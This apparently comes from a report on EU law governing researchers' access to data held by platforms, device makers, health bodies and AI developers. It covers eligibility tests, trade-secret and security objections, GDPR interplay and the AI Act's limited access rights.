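EU law has no single test for who counts as a non-commercial or public-interest researcher. Eligibility depends mainly on the applicants and their ties to companies under the DSA and the Data Act, but on what they want to do with the data under the health data regulation. A commercial firm that cannot get a platform's internal data may still be able to apply for hospital records, and a university team with company funding may qualify under one law but not another. The Digital Omnibus would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR based on how the research is done, regardless of who employs the researchers.

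| Law | Decisive words | Can a company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, internal data | Affiliated to a "research organisation" and "independent from commercial interests" | No |
| DSA, public data | "independent from commercial interests" | Hardly ever |
| Data Act, Article 21 | "not-for-profit basis" or a "public-interest mission", with no "significant influence" by companies | Only with a legally recognised mission |
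| Copyright directive, Article 3 | "research organisation", with no "decisive influence" by a company that sees the results first | Only if it reinvests all its profits in research or has a recognised mission |
| GDPR, as the Commission would amend it | "may also aim to further a commercial interest" | Yes |
| Health data regulation | "development and innovation activities for products or services" | Yes |

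### What is a research organisation?

Vetted researchers under the DSA must belong to a research organisation, as defined in the 2019 copyright directive. The definition covers a university, a research institute or any other body whose primary goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. The body must also work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises.

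The definition excludes a body if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. According to the directive's preamble, such influence means control through the body's structure, for example as a shareholder or member. An institute owned by a car company would be excluded if the company could read its findings six months before everyone else. A university would probably qualify even if the same company funded its transport lab and got the same early access under the contract, because the company doesn't control the university.

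A German court also required strong proof of a company's influence. LAION, a non-profit, had compiled a dataset of almost six billion links to images with descriptions, which companies used to train image generators. A photographer sued because LAION had copied one of his pictures. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court found that LAION could rely on Germany's version of the directive's research exception. Some of LAION's members worked for AI companies, but the court found that this did not prove that a company controlled LAION or saw its results first. An appeal court upheld the outcome in December 2025.

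Under the DSA, the term can also include civil society organisations that conduct scientific research mainly to support their public-interest mission, as Coimisiún na Meán explains in its FAQs. A charity with a research department that studies election manipulation could therefore seek internal data, but a campaign group that occasionally publishes a survey would have a weaker claim.

### When is a researcher independent from commercial interests?

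The DSA does not define independence from commercial interests. In its FAQs, Coimisiún na Meán addresses whether past funding from a platform, or past work with one, is a problem. It says that applicants must demonstrate their independence, but it does not set a maximum share of company funding or a waiting period after a project with a platform.

Some company money is probably acceptable, because regulators would have less reason to ask for each funder's name and the amount if all of it were ruled out. It matters more whether a company could profit from the data or the findings. If the medical team from the earlier sections studied health videos on TikTok, a grant from a maker of hospital beds would raise few doubts, but one from a rival video app would raise serious doubts. Money from TikTok would cause a different problem, because the team might go easy on its funder.

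For public data, the platform itself applies this test first, and the vaguer the test, the easier it is to refuse a critic.

### How the Data Act's test differs

Article 21 of the Data Act requires researchers to act on a not-for-profit basis or have a public-interest mission. It also excludes organisations over which companies have significant influence, if that influence is likely to give the companies preferential access to the results.

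Significant influence is easier to prove than decisive influence. Suppose a company pays 60% of a non-profit institute's budget, has no seat on its board and may read each report three months before publication. The institute could well count as a research organisation, because the company does not control it, though its researchers would still have to prove their independence under the DSA. It would probably fail the Data Act's test, because an institute that might close without the company's money has good reason to consider the company's wishes. It would have a much better chance of passing if the contract gave the company no early access to the reports.

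### Why companies can apply for health data

A drug company and a university will be able to apply for the same records under the health data regulation. The regulation permits health research, which can include developing new products. Only public bodies can apply for certain other purposes, such as official statistics.

The regulation relies on other safeguards against commercial misuse. Applicants must work in a secure environment and show that they have suitable expertise. They must publish their results within 18 months of finishing the work, so a company cannot lawfully withhold an embarrassing finding. Member states may charge university researchers lower fees, which gives them some advantage without excluding companies.

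### How the Omnibus would define scientific research

The GDPR has special rules for scientific research, but its articles do not define the term. Its preamble calls for a broad reading that includes "privately funded research". The Commission's proposal would put much of this reading into an article, which has more legal force than the preamble.

*What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes the proposed definition in full. Research would have to add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and meet the ethical standards of its field. A commercial aim would not disqualify it.

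The definition matters because it decides who would benefit from the lighter rules on personal data proposed in the EU's Digital Omnibus. *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, lists the main changes. Researchers could reuse data collected for another purpose without checking whether the two purposes are compatible. The proposal would also confirm that research can be a legitimate interest, one of the GDPR's legal grounds, and in some cases relax the duty to inform people about the use of their data.

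These changes could help the chatbot company more than the medical team that wants to examine it, because they would not give the team any conversations to study. If the company's own studies counted as scientific research, the company could more easily reuse the conversations it already has, although it would still need a separate legal ground for health data.

#### The Council's version

An early draft in the Council of the EU appeared to drop the definition, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. The Council's June draft contains a stricter version of the definition, which requires research to take place in "an autonomous and independent manner", follow a systematic method and produce "verifiable and transparent results".

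Independence means something different in the draft than in the DSA. According to the draft's preamble, researchers should be "free from undue pressure", but private companies can conduct scientific research and its results can serve commercial purposes. A company's scientists could therefore qualify if their managers did not dictate the findings. The preamble also treats publication as one way of being transparent, subject to trade secrets. An AI developer that tests its own model and publishes a short summary might still meet the definition, though outsiders would find its results hard to verify.

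In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the presidency that led the negotiations counts the common definition among the draft's simplifications, but acknowledges that many governments were concerned about the lack of an impact assessment. Without one, it is hard to predict how much more company research would benefit from the lighter rules.

#### The dispute in Parliament

Two members of the European Parliament lead its work on the proposal. Their joint draft report of June 2026 largely kept the Commission's definition, but they have since proposed opposing versions, according to Wyber. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, follows the OECD's template for research and development, which covers the development of new products. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would delete the sentence on commercial interests and limit the definition to autonomous work in the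 public interest.

Other members want to delete the definition because they fear it would weaken data protection. Wyber replies that without one, regulators and courts would have to keep deciding case by case. He has a point, but a vague definition would also leave many decisions to them. For example, the phrase "apply existing knowledge in novel ways" could describe much ordinary product development.

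Members also disagree about AI. Some amendments would confirm that developing, training and testing AI systems can be scientific research, while others would exclude the development, training or optimisation of AI. An exclusion aimed at AI companies could also affect the people who examine them, because auditors sometimes train a copy of a model further to find out whether it has learned something dangerous that ordinary questions do not reveal.

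In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutions, asks for research to be defined by its nature and methods instead of its expected use. It also wants the text to cover reproducibility research, which repeats earlier work to check it. This would help auditors too, because repeating a company's safety test and getting the same result is useful even if it adds little new knowledge.

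### Do the GDPR and the Data Act conflict?

In December 2025 Wyber argued that the Omnibus contains two different definitions of scientific research, and that the one in the Data Act would exclude collaboration with industry. The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE) makes the same complaint and wants the GDPR's wording in both laws. Microsoft convened the alliance in 2017 and is one of its nine members, most of which are library organisations.

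The passage that Wyber quotes requires public bodies that charge fees to encourage the reuse of certain protected data "for non-commercial purposes, such as scientific research purposes", but it does not define such purposes. It comes from the EU's 2022 Data Governance Act, where it also requires public bodies to encourage reuse by small companies and start-ups. In the June draft of the Council of the EU, the rules on these fees concern data that public bodies hold and do not affect who can get data from a company. At worst, a university that works with a large company might miss a discount on the fees.

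Another passage suggests that the drafters think scientific research can be commercial. A May draft by the Council of the EU would exempt exchanges between researchers for "non-commercial scientific research purposes" from the rules on reusing protected public-sector data. The word "non-commercial" would be unnecessary if all scientific research were non-commercial.

Wyber and EARE could have made a stronger argument about Article 21 of the Data Act. A start-up laboratory's work could count as scientific research under the proposed GDPR definition, but an authority could not share company data with the laboratory under Article 21. The two rules are compatible because the GDPR governs the use of personal data, while Article 21 covers who may receive data from an authority. But if a university and a start-up studied a flood together, the authority could share a phone operator's data with the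 university, and the university could not pass the data on to the start-up.

### Who may copy texts and data for automated analysis?

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends or other information. It usually requires copying the material first, which copyright law would often forbid. The 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for such copying.

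| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Can the rightholder opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid it? | No | Yes |
| How long may copies be kept? | As long as the research needs them, including to verify results | As long as the mining needs them |

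Suppose the medical team wants to compare a chatbot's advice with 20,000 web pages that the chatbot cites. Because the team is part of a university, it may copy the pages under Article 3 even if some publishers have opted out of text and data mining. A commercial audit firm would have to rely on Article 4 and leave out those publishers' pages. If the best medical journals had opted out, the firm could compare the advice only with the chatbot's weaker sources.

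Both exceptions require lawful access, so neither lets a researcher bypass a paywall. They permit copying but not publication, so a team cannot rely on them to put its collection online for others to check.

The directive deals with mixed projects better than the Data Act does. According to its preamble, research organisations can use Article 3 in partnerships with companies and rely on a partner's technical tools. The Commission is consulting on a single copyright exception for research across the EU. Wyber expects that such an exception would need a definition of research, so the outcome of the dispute over the GDPR could also affect copyright.

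### Five applicants compared

The table assumes that the project is suitable and the applicants can protect the data. The column on health data shows who could apply once the research rules take effect in 2029, and the last column uses the Commission's proposed definition. Most of the answers are predictions, because regulators and courts have decided very few cases.

| Applicant | DSA, internal data | DSA, public data | Data Act, Article 21 | Text and data mining | Health data | Scientific research under the GDPR |
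|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group with industry funding | Yes, if independent of the funder | Yes, if independent of the funder | Probably, unless the funder sees results first | Article 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Non-profit AI evaluator that AI companies pay | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably Article 3 | Yes | Probably |
| Commercial audit firm | No | No | No | Article 4 | Yes | Only if the work adds to general knowledge |
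| Journalist at a commercial newspaper | No | Doubtful | Unlikely | Article 4 | Only for health research | Unlikely |
| Unaffiliated researcher | No | Yes | Yes, if not for profit | Usually Article 4 | Yes, with suitable expertise | Yes |

A non-profit AI evaluator with paying clients is the hardest case. Its non-profit status helps it qualify as a research organisation, but it has a commercial interest in keeping its clients. A regulator could worry that the evaluator would report leniently on a client, or that data it obtained from a client's competitor would help the client.

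The evaluator might have a better chance of approval with a separate research team funded by foundations. Coimisiún na Meán requires every researcher named in an application to meet the conditions, so it would matter who pays each of them and whether they also work for clients. The evaluator would also need to keep clients from seeing the findings early. Approval would still be uncertain, because the evaluator would depend on AI companies for much of its income.

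A commercial audit firm can sometimes get data in a role other than researcher. A very large platform may hire it for the yearly audit under the DSA, or an authority may delegate technical work to it under the Data Act. Either way, the firm works on someone else's question and cannot keep the data for its own study.

Journalists can apply under the DSA, but a newspaper reporter usually doesn't belong to a research organisation. For public data, the main obstacle is the newspaper's commercial interest in the story, though that interest may be weaker at a non-profit newsroom. Failing the GDPR's research test would matter less to journalists, because the GDPR separately requires member states to make allowances for journalism.

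An unaffiliated researcher who wants access to public posts may find the practical requirements harder to meet than the legal ones, because personal data is harder to keep secure without a university's servers and lawyers. For text and data mining, some countries allow more than the directive requires. Germany, for example, extends its research exception to individuals who work for non-commercial purposes.

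### Should the law exclude commercial researchers?

The simplest reason to exclude commercial researchers is that they may work for a competitor. An online marketplace's internal data can include prices, sales and the results of expensive experiments. A rival could request these data by claiming to study consumer harm. The law could forbid the rival to use the data for its own products, but this would be hard to enforce once the rival's staff had read them.

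A business interest can also distort the research itself. Without falsifying anything, a funder can pay for research on some questions and not others, or delay a report until the public has lost interest. People may accept the use of their posts and conversations in a study of teenage depression, but they are less likely to accept it for a consultancy's product.

University researchers can also have commercial interests. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users. His private company passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Kogan would have qualified under a rule based only on where researchers work, which is a good reason for the DSA to require independence from commercial interests as well.

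The main argument against excluding company researchers is that companies employ many of the people who know how to examine AI systems. Excluding them may leave complicated data to researchers who lack the skills to analyse it. Universities and companies also often work together, as EARE points out, though Microsoft's involvement gives the alliance a reason to say so. A strict rule can force a university to choose between access to company data and working with engineers who could help analyse it.

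Wyber reports that Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, wants to define research "by its purpose, methodology and contribution to knowledge". This definition makes sense for the GDPR, which regulates how people use data they already have. It is riskier as the only test of who may demand data, because an applicant can describe almost any project as a contribution to knowledge, while an employment contract is easy to check.

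The Data Act's focus on preferential access would be a good basis for a compromise. A mixed team could work in a secure environment, publish its results for everyone at the same time and give no company a copy of the data. This would remove most of the risk that a competitor or funder profits from the research. But a company's engineers could still remember what they saw, so a regulator might have to exclude direct competitors.

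## When can a company refuse or limit access?

A company can object to sharing data that contain trade secrets or concern identifiable people, or when access would weaken the security of its service. Under most EU laws, these objections affect how researchers see the data more than whether they see them, and the company does not make the final decision. The Data Act gives manufacturers more freedom to refuse requests from device owners, and the Digital Omnibus would expand that freedom.

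### What is a trade secret?

*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that it is not generally known or easily accessible to people who normally work with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. These conditions are easier to apply to some kinds of information about AI systems than to others.

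| Item | Is it a trade secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | Almost certainly | A rival with a copy could run the model without paying to train it |
| Weights that the developer has published | No | Anyone can download them |
| Training data | Often | The selection can be secret even if every page in it is public |
| Ranking rules | The details, usually | The DSA already makes platforms explain the main parameters in their terms |
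| Safety test results | Disputed | A bad result can hurt the company without helping a rival |

Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier sections tested its product with 5,000 questions about drug doses and found that 4% of the answers were dangerous. The questions could well be a trade secret, since a rival could save months of work by reusing them. The 4% figure is harder to classify because no rival could use it to build a better chatbot. But the directive's preamble treats information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests. The figure could meet that test, since customers might leave if they read it. On that reading, almost any damaging information that a company keeps secret could be a trade secret. A narrower reading seems better because the directive aims to protect know-how and innovation rather than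 reputations.

Trade secret law also lets outsiders discover a secret by observing, studying or testing a publicly available product, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The medical team can therefore ask the chatbot thousands of questions and work out what its hidden instructions probably are, although the company might argue that its terms of use forbid this.

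The directive does not override other EU laws that require disclosure. A company that proves something is a trade secret may therefore still have to disclose it, depending on the law under which the researcher requests access.

| Law | What the company can do about a trade secret | Who decides a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, internal data | Ask for an amended request and offer an alternative | Digital Services Coordinator |
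| DSA, public data | No special procedure | Courts; the Commission for systematic breaches |
| Data Act, device users | Insist on confidentiality measures, and refuse in exceptional cases | Competent authority, dispute settlement body or court |
| Data Act, public authorities | Identify the secrets and insist on protection | Competent authority |
| GDPR, access to one's own data | Ask for the secret to be weighed against the right of access | Data protection authority or court |
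| Health data regulation, from 2029 | Tell the access body which data need protection, and why | Health data access body |

Under the health data regulation, the health data access body must refuse a researcher's request if access would create a serious risk to a trade secret and no safeguard can deal with that risk.

### What does a claim of secrecy do under the DSA?

Under Article 40(5), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a company can object to a reasoned request on grounds of secrecy only if it believes that access "will lead to significant vulnerabilities". A ranking log may stay about as secret as before if researchers can study it only in a secure environment and cannot copy it.

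The preamble to the European Commission's delegated regulation supports this reading. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify a different means of access with stricter security. When a company objects, the coordinator must consider whether the company has substantiated the vulnerability, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the planned conditions of access already reduce the risk. If the company does not supply further information the coordinator requests, the coordinator decides without it.

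The alternative the company must offer may not suit the research. Suppose the medical team asks for the results of an experiment that compared two versions of the chatbot and a description of how they differed. The company might offer the error rates for both versions but withhold the description. The team could then show that one version was more dangerous, but not why. That may be enough if the project is about the size of the risk, but if it is about whether cautious instructions reduce the risk, the alternative would defeat the project's purpose and the coordinator should reject it.

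A coordinator may struggle to tell whether a description of an experiment would help a competitor. It can consult independent experts, who must declare that they have no financial or personal ties to the company or the researchers. Such experts could be hard to find in cases about AI systems, since many of the people who know how a large chatbot works have worked for a company that makes one.

When companies publish their data catalogues, they should also consider whether describing a dataset could reveal confidential information. A company could use this as a reason to leave out a sensitive dataset, although researchers may still request data that the catalogue does not mention.

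Publicly accessible data raise fewer problems because a post that anyone can read is not a secret. A company might claim that the hidden metadata fields that come with a post are trade secrets, but a programmer can easily read them, so they would probably fail the Trade Secrets Directive's first condition, that the information be secret.

### The two rules in the Data Act

The Data Act has one rule for device users and another for public authorities. Device users face the stricter one.

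Suppose a patient asks the maker of a glucose monitor to send the monitor's data to the medical team, and the maker considers the raw sensor readings a trade secret because they reveal how it calibrates the device. The maker must identify the readings as secret and agree with the team on proportionate safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement or limits on who may open the files. If they cannot agree, or if the team breaks the agreement, the maker may withhold the readings or stop sending them.

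The maker may refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances. It must show with objective evidence that it is highly likely to suffer serious economic damage despite the safeguards. Such evidence could include how new the product is or whether the maker could enforce its rights in the country where the data would go. The maker must explain a refusal in writing and notify the competent authority. The patient can complain or go to court, but the team has no readings while the dispute is pending.

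When a public authority makes a request under Chapter V, the company has no separate right to refuse because of trade secrets. It has to disclose trade secrets only where strictly necessary for the purpose of the request, and the authority must take measures to protect them before receiving them. A phone operator could therefore insist that a flood agency keep the location of its masts confidential, but it could not cite trade secrets to withhold the movement counts.

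The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would give manufacturers another ground for refusing device users' requests. They could refuse if disclosure created a high risk that a trade secret would unlawfully reach entities in countries with weaker protection than the EU, or EU companies that such entities control. They would not also have to show that serious economic damage was likely. The Omnibus would narrow the situations in which authorities can request data, but would leave the protection of trade secrets largely unchanged for those requests.

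The new ground would matter little to an EU university working alone, but it could hurt an international project, because a manufacturer could object to a partner's country rather than to anything the partner has done. The proposal does not list the countries with weaker protection, so each company would initially judge this for itself. A list would make refusals easier to predict, though it would probably cause diplomatic trouble.

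### What did the Court of Justice decide about trade secrets?

In the leading case on secrecy and automated decisions, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, but the company refused to give all the details, citing trade secrets.

Austrian law helped the company because, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, people generally had no right of access under the GDPR if the information would jeopardise a trade secret. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether this was lawful. The CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, gave two answers that matter for outside scrutiny.

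The first concerns what the company must explain, which the law firm CMS summarises as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it" in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025). A person is entitled to know, in terms they can understand, which of their data the system used and how it used them to produce the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough because few people could understand it. The company might instead explain how far the result would have changed if the person's data had been different, for example if CK had lived at the same address for longer.

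If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake, according to Lawyersweek's *Automated credit assessment*.

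#### How far does the judgment help researchers?

The ruling does not give researchers a right to an explanation, because the Court was interpreting a right that belongs to the person affected by a decision. Its reasoning rests largely on that person's need to understand and challenge the decision, and a researcher studying how a credit model treats people in general has no decision to challenge.

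Researchers can collect these explanations through volunteers. Suppose a team recruits 100 people whom the same lender has rejected, and each asks for an explanation. The lender could no longer refuse them just by saying that its method is a trade secret. If 30 of the volunteers learn that they would have received the loan if they had lived at a different address, the team has good evidence that the system relies on location. But the team would not know how often this happens among all applicants, and it would depend on the lender's own account of its system.

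The judgment would help the medical team less, because a chatbot's advice is not usually an automated decision in the legal sense. Its idea that a neutral body should inspect the secret would still be useful if the company objected under the DSA. The judgment would not bind the Digital Services Coordinator, but the coordinator can ask for the information it needs, and it would be odd for it to accept the company's description of a file that nobody else had seen.

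A neutral authority can inspect a secret document and decide whether the company must disclose it, but if it decides against disclosure, researchers get nothing they can analyse. This is a bigger problem for scientists, who usually need the data, than for a customer like CK, who may be satisfied with a correct explanation.

### When is security a good reason to limit access?

Some data can help people cause harm even if they have no commercial value. A log of questions that got past a chatbot's safety filter would give others working methods for getting past it. A platform's rules for detecting fake accounts would help anyone who wants to create such accounts.

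The DSA treats security objections like trade secret objections, so the coordinator asks whether the danger is real, how serious it is and whether the conditions of access reduce it. The answers may differ between parts of the same dataset. If the medical team requests failed conversations about drug doses, the company has a weak case for hiding that a patient with a headache received a wrong dose, but a much stronger case for protecting a phrase that switches off the filter for every subject. The coordinator could let the team study the conversations in a secure environment, with the phrase replaced by a code.

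Disclosing documents that explain the data, such as a codebook or a diagram of the system's architecture, can also create a significant vulnerability. If it would, the delegated regulation requires the company to tell the coordinator and to propose other information where possible. Too many substitutions would make the data hard to interpret, so researchers have good reason to say in their application which documents are essential.

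Under the Data Act, a manufacturer and a user can agree by contract to restrict access to data if access could undermine the product's legal security requirements and seriously harm people's health, safety or security. An insulin pump maker could reasonably rely on this to protect data that would let a stranger control a pump, but would find it much harder to justify restricting access to last month's glucose readings. The copyright directive also lets publishers protect the security of their networks against text and data mining, but the measures must go no further than necessary.

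Publication is the hardest part because a team that finds a serious weakness in a safety filter has promised to publish its results, which attackers can also read. Security researchers often tell the company first and publish once it has had time to fix the fault. The DSA allows this because it requires vetted researchers to publish within a "reasonable period" rather than immediately. It does not specify how long a company may take, but a company that never fixes the fault should not be able to delay publication forever.

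### Can a company refuse because the data are personal?

Under the DSA, a company cannot ask for a data request to be amended solely because it covers personal data. A company could argue that private messages are confidential information, but it would still have to show that access creates a significant vulnerability. The European Commission lets the coordinator decide how researchers must protect personal data, and forbids the company to add its own conditions on how researchers process that data.

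The company may still argue that the GDPR comes first. The DSA and the Data Act both apply "without prejudice" to the GDPR, so they do not override it just because they are newer and more specific. Wünschelbaum points out in *Without Prejudice to What?* that this clause does not explain how two laws apply to the same data. He argues that the GDPR provides the framework for weighing the interests, while the newer laws help determine what counts as legitimate and what people can expect. On this view, a platform's users should expect some research on their data because Article 40 of the DSA provides for it. But many users have never heard of Article 40, so this expectation is partly a legal fiction.

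#### What the data protection board has said

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026. The guidelines have no section on Article 40, so they do not settle researchers' duties. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) acknowledges that respondents noticed this gap and says it will address the subject separately.

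The changes from the 2025 draft that the EDPB lists do not concern researchers' access either. They cover matters such as the legal basis for searching for illegal content, manipulative design, users' choice of feed and whether platforms may store a child's age. The final version does stress that coordinators and data protection authorities should consult each other. This could help with applications for data, since a data protection authority can still find that researchers broke the GDPR after a coordinator has approved their application.

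Until the board fills the gap, the most useful guidance comes from two broader EDPB documents. The EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) for consultation in April. It finalised *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which cover legitimate interests, on 10 November.

#### The researchers' legal basis

The legal ground that vetted researchers rely on, either a task in the public interest or legitimate interests, depends mostly on who employs them. A public-interest task must have a basis in EU or national law, such as a law that makes research one of a university's duties. Private institutes can also use this ground if the law covers their work. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks, so a state university may have to find a law that supports the public-interest ground.

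According to the EDPB, a private institute that relies on legitimate interests must meet three conditions. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. It must need the personal data, meaning that it could not reasonably achieve the same result as effectively in a less intrusive way. The interests and rights of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh the institute's interest.

The medical team's interest is in finding out whether a chatbot gives patients dangerous advice. For that it needs real conversations, but not the patients' names. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because people who told a chatbot about a miscarriage or an addiction probably did not expect a stranger to read it. The EDPB says that genuine research can often carry significant weight here. But safeguards count in the team's favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so a compulsory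 impact assessment would not count.

Health data need a further legal ground. The delegated regulation refers to two such grounds, substantial public interest and scientific research, which both depend on EU or national law. Germany, for example, allows researchers to use sensitive data without consent if the research requires it and the researchers' interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. In a country without such a rule, even a team with a sound project could lack a legal ground. Consent would hardly help, because the team cannot ask millions of people for it.

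Researchers may also use sensitive data in public posts if the person it concerns has manifestly made it public, but the EDPB sets a high threshold. The person must have actively chosen to publish, so researchers should check whether the platform makes posts public by default. A video blogger who talks about her depression probably meets the test, but a photo of her in hospital posted by a friend does not.

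#### Safeguards and people's rights

The EDPB wants researchers to use anonymous data where possible and pseudonymised data otherwise. They may use data that directly identify people only if this is strictly necessary and proportionate. Other safeguards include ethical review, secure environments and care in publishing results.

Researchers must normally tell people that they are using their data. If researchers cannot reach these people, or if doing so would take disproportionate effort, they can publish a notice instead. People can ask researchers to erase their data, but researchers may refuse if erasure would seriously impair the research and they have suitable safeguards. The right to object is also limited when the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

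#### Who is responsible for the data?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The delegated regulation does not expressly specify the controller of the data that researchers receive. It gives the company and the researchers separate legal grounds for processing personal data, which suggests that the company would be responsible for sending the right data securely and the research organisation for the analysis.

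The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital companies, offers a comparison that supports this. It requires Google's owner, Alphabet, to share search data with rival search engines. In a letter to the Commission about the proposed terms for this sharing, the board's chair, Talus (2026), welcomed the plan to treat Alphabet and each rival as separate controllers.

If two universities design a study together, they may be joint controllers and should agree on who answers questions and who deals with a leak. A firm that only runs the secure environment on their instructions would probably be a processor, with fewer duties. The EDPB advises everyone involved to document these roles so that people know where to exercise their rights.

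### Are the companies' objections convincing?

The argument about leaks is partly right, because every extra person with access adds some risk, and the Cambridge Analytica affair showed that a university researcher can pass on a platform's data. But that researcher, Kogan, had his own copy of the data. In a secure environment, he would have had to copy tens of millions of profiles from a screen while the system recorded his access. A secure environment works best against the theft of large datasets. It does little to stop someone from remembering a single fact, which could be the valuable part of a trade secret.

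Companies have a stronger case for restricting access to protect themselves from competitors when the data reveal how their service works than when the data show what happened on it. A rival could copy a ranking rule, but it would gain much less from a count of users who saw a false claim about a vaccine. The Digital Markets Act also weakens this argument when search engines make it. If Alphabet can share ranking, query, click and view data with direct competitors under suitable conditions, it is hard to see why a university that doesn't compete with it should always be a greater threat. The comparison is limited because users' data must be anonymous under the Act, and Talus warns that the proposed measures might not be sufficient elsewhere.

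Some companies also sell data similar to what they are reluctant to give researchers. X charges developers for access to posts, and Reddit has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. A company that does this cannot easily claim that sharing the same posts with a university would endanger its business or its users. It may prefer to be paid, which is not a ground for refusal under the DSA. But these deals mostly cover public posts, so the argument is much weaker for private messages or unpublished experiments.

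Users' privacy is the most serious objection, and it would apply even if every company were honest. Removing names from chat histories does not make them anonymous. Someone who mentions a rare disease, a small town and a job as a headteacher may be easy to recognise from a single conversation. Even a table of totals can reveal information about someone if one of its cells counts only one person.

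A company's privacy objection is less persuasive if it lets its own engineers read users' conversations to improve the product, because it has already accepted that some strangers will see them. Users may trust the company more than a university they have never heard of, or they may trust it less. Either way, the company has an interest in what the researchers might find, which is a good reason to let a regulator decide on the objection.

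### Which safeguards answer which objection?

| Objection | Safeguard | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers could leak the data | Secure environment with personal logins, access records and no downloads | People can still remember or photograph what they see |
| A competitor could benefit | Checks on independence, confidentiality agreements, no early access to results | A researcher may later take a job with a rival |
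| The data reveal a secret method | Leaving out or coding the fields that reveal it | Some studies are about the method itself |
| Attackers could exploit the findings | Warning the company first and delaying the details for a fixed period | The company may not fix the fault in time |
| Users could lose their privacy | Pseudonymised data, ethical review, checks on everything that leaves the environment | Rare cases may still be recognisable |

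For the medical team, a reasonable arrangement would combine several of these. The company could place the conversations, without names or account details, in an environment run by a third party. If the company ran the environment itself, it could see from the access records what its critics were looking for. The team could take out only totals that cover at least ten patients and short examples that it has rewritten so that nobody can recognise the patient.

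A review before publication could give the company 30 days to point out a trade secret or a security risk, but no right to change the conclusions. The delegated regulation does not let companies themselves impose such conditions on the use of personal data, so the coordinator would have to include the review in the reasoned request. The team would benefit from proposing it in the application, with a fixed deadline, before the company proposes a longer one.

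## Does the AI Act give independent researchers access to AI models?

The AI Act has no counterpart to Article 40 of the DSA, so researchers cannot use it to demand a company's data or access to its models. The Commission has the strongest rights under the Act. It can demand a model's weights and appoint outside experts to test the model, but those experts must keep what they learn confidential. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice have promised to let outside evaluators test their most advanced models, though the companies choose the evaluators.

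The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It gave the AI Office more powers and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but did not add a right of access for researchers.

| Who | What they can obtain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Summaries of training content, entries in the EU database | None |
| Companies that build on a general-purpose AI model | Documentation of what the model can and cannot do | They plan to use the model in their own systems |
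| National market surveillance authorities | Documentation, training and test data, source code | High-risk systems only; source code as a last resort |
| Bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documentation that the Act requires | They must ask the market surveillance authority |
| Scientific panel | Documentation and information about models | The Commission must agree to request it |
| Commission, through the AI Office | Documentation, information and access to models, including weights | Checking compliance or investigating systemic risks |
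| Experts whom the Commission appoints | Whatever their part of the evaluation requires | Independence and confidentiality |
| Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice | Test access to the most advanced models | The company selects them |

### What can the public see?

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The AI Office's template asks providers to list the main datasets and, for scraped websites, the domain names that supplied the most content. The medical team from the earlier sections could use a summary to check whether a chatbot's developer had scraped a well-known drug database. The team could not see which pages the developer kept or how they affected the chatbot's answers. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market before August 2025.

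Article 71 creates an EU database of high-risk AI systems, such as tools that rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Each entry names the provider and describes the system's purpose. This helps researchers find systems to study but doesn't give them access to the systems or their data. The database will probably contain little before 2 December 2027, when the rules for these systems start to apply.

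Providers must also register a system in one of these areas if they decide it is not high-risk. The July amendments removed the short explanation of that decision from the entry, so outsiders will see which exception a provider relies on but not why it thinks the exception applies.

Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain under Article 85, and the AI Office can use its powers in response even before it opens an investigation. For example, the medical team could send the Office a few hundred dangerous answers. But as under the DSA, the team would have no right to see what the Office then finds.

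### What can regulators see?

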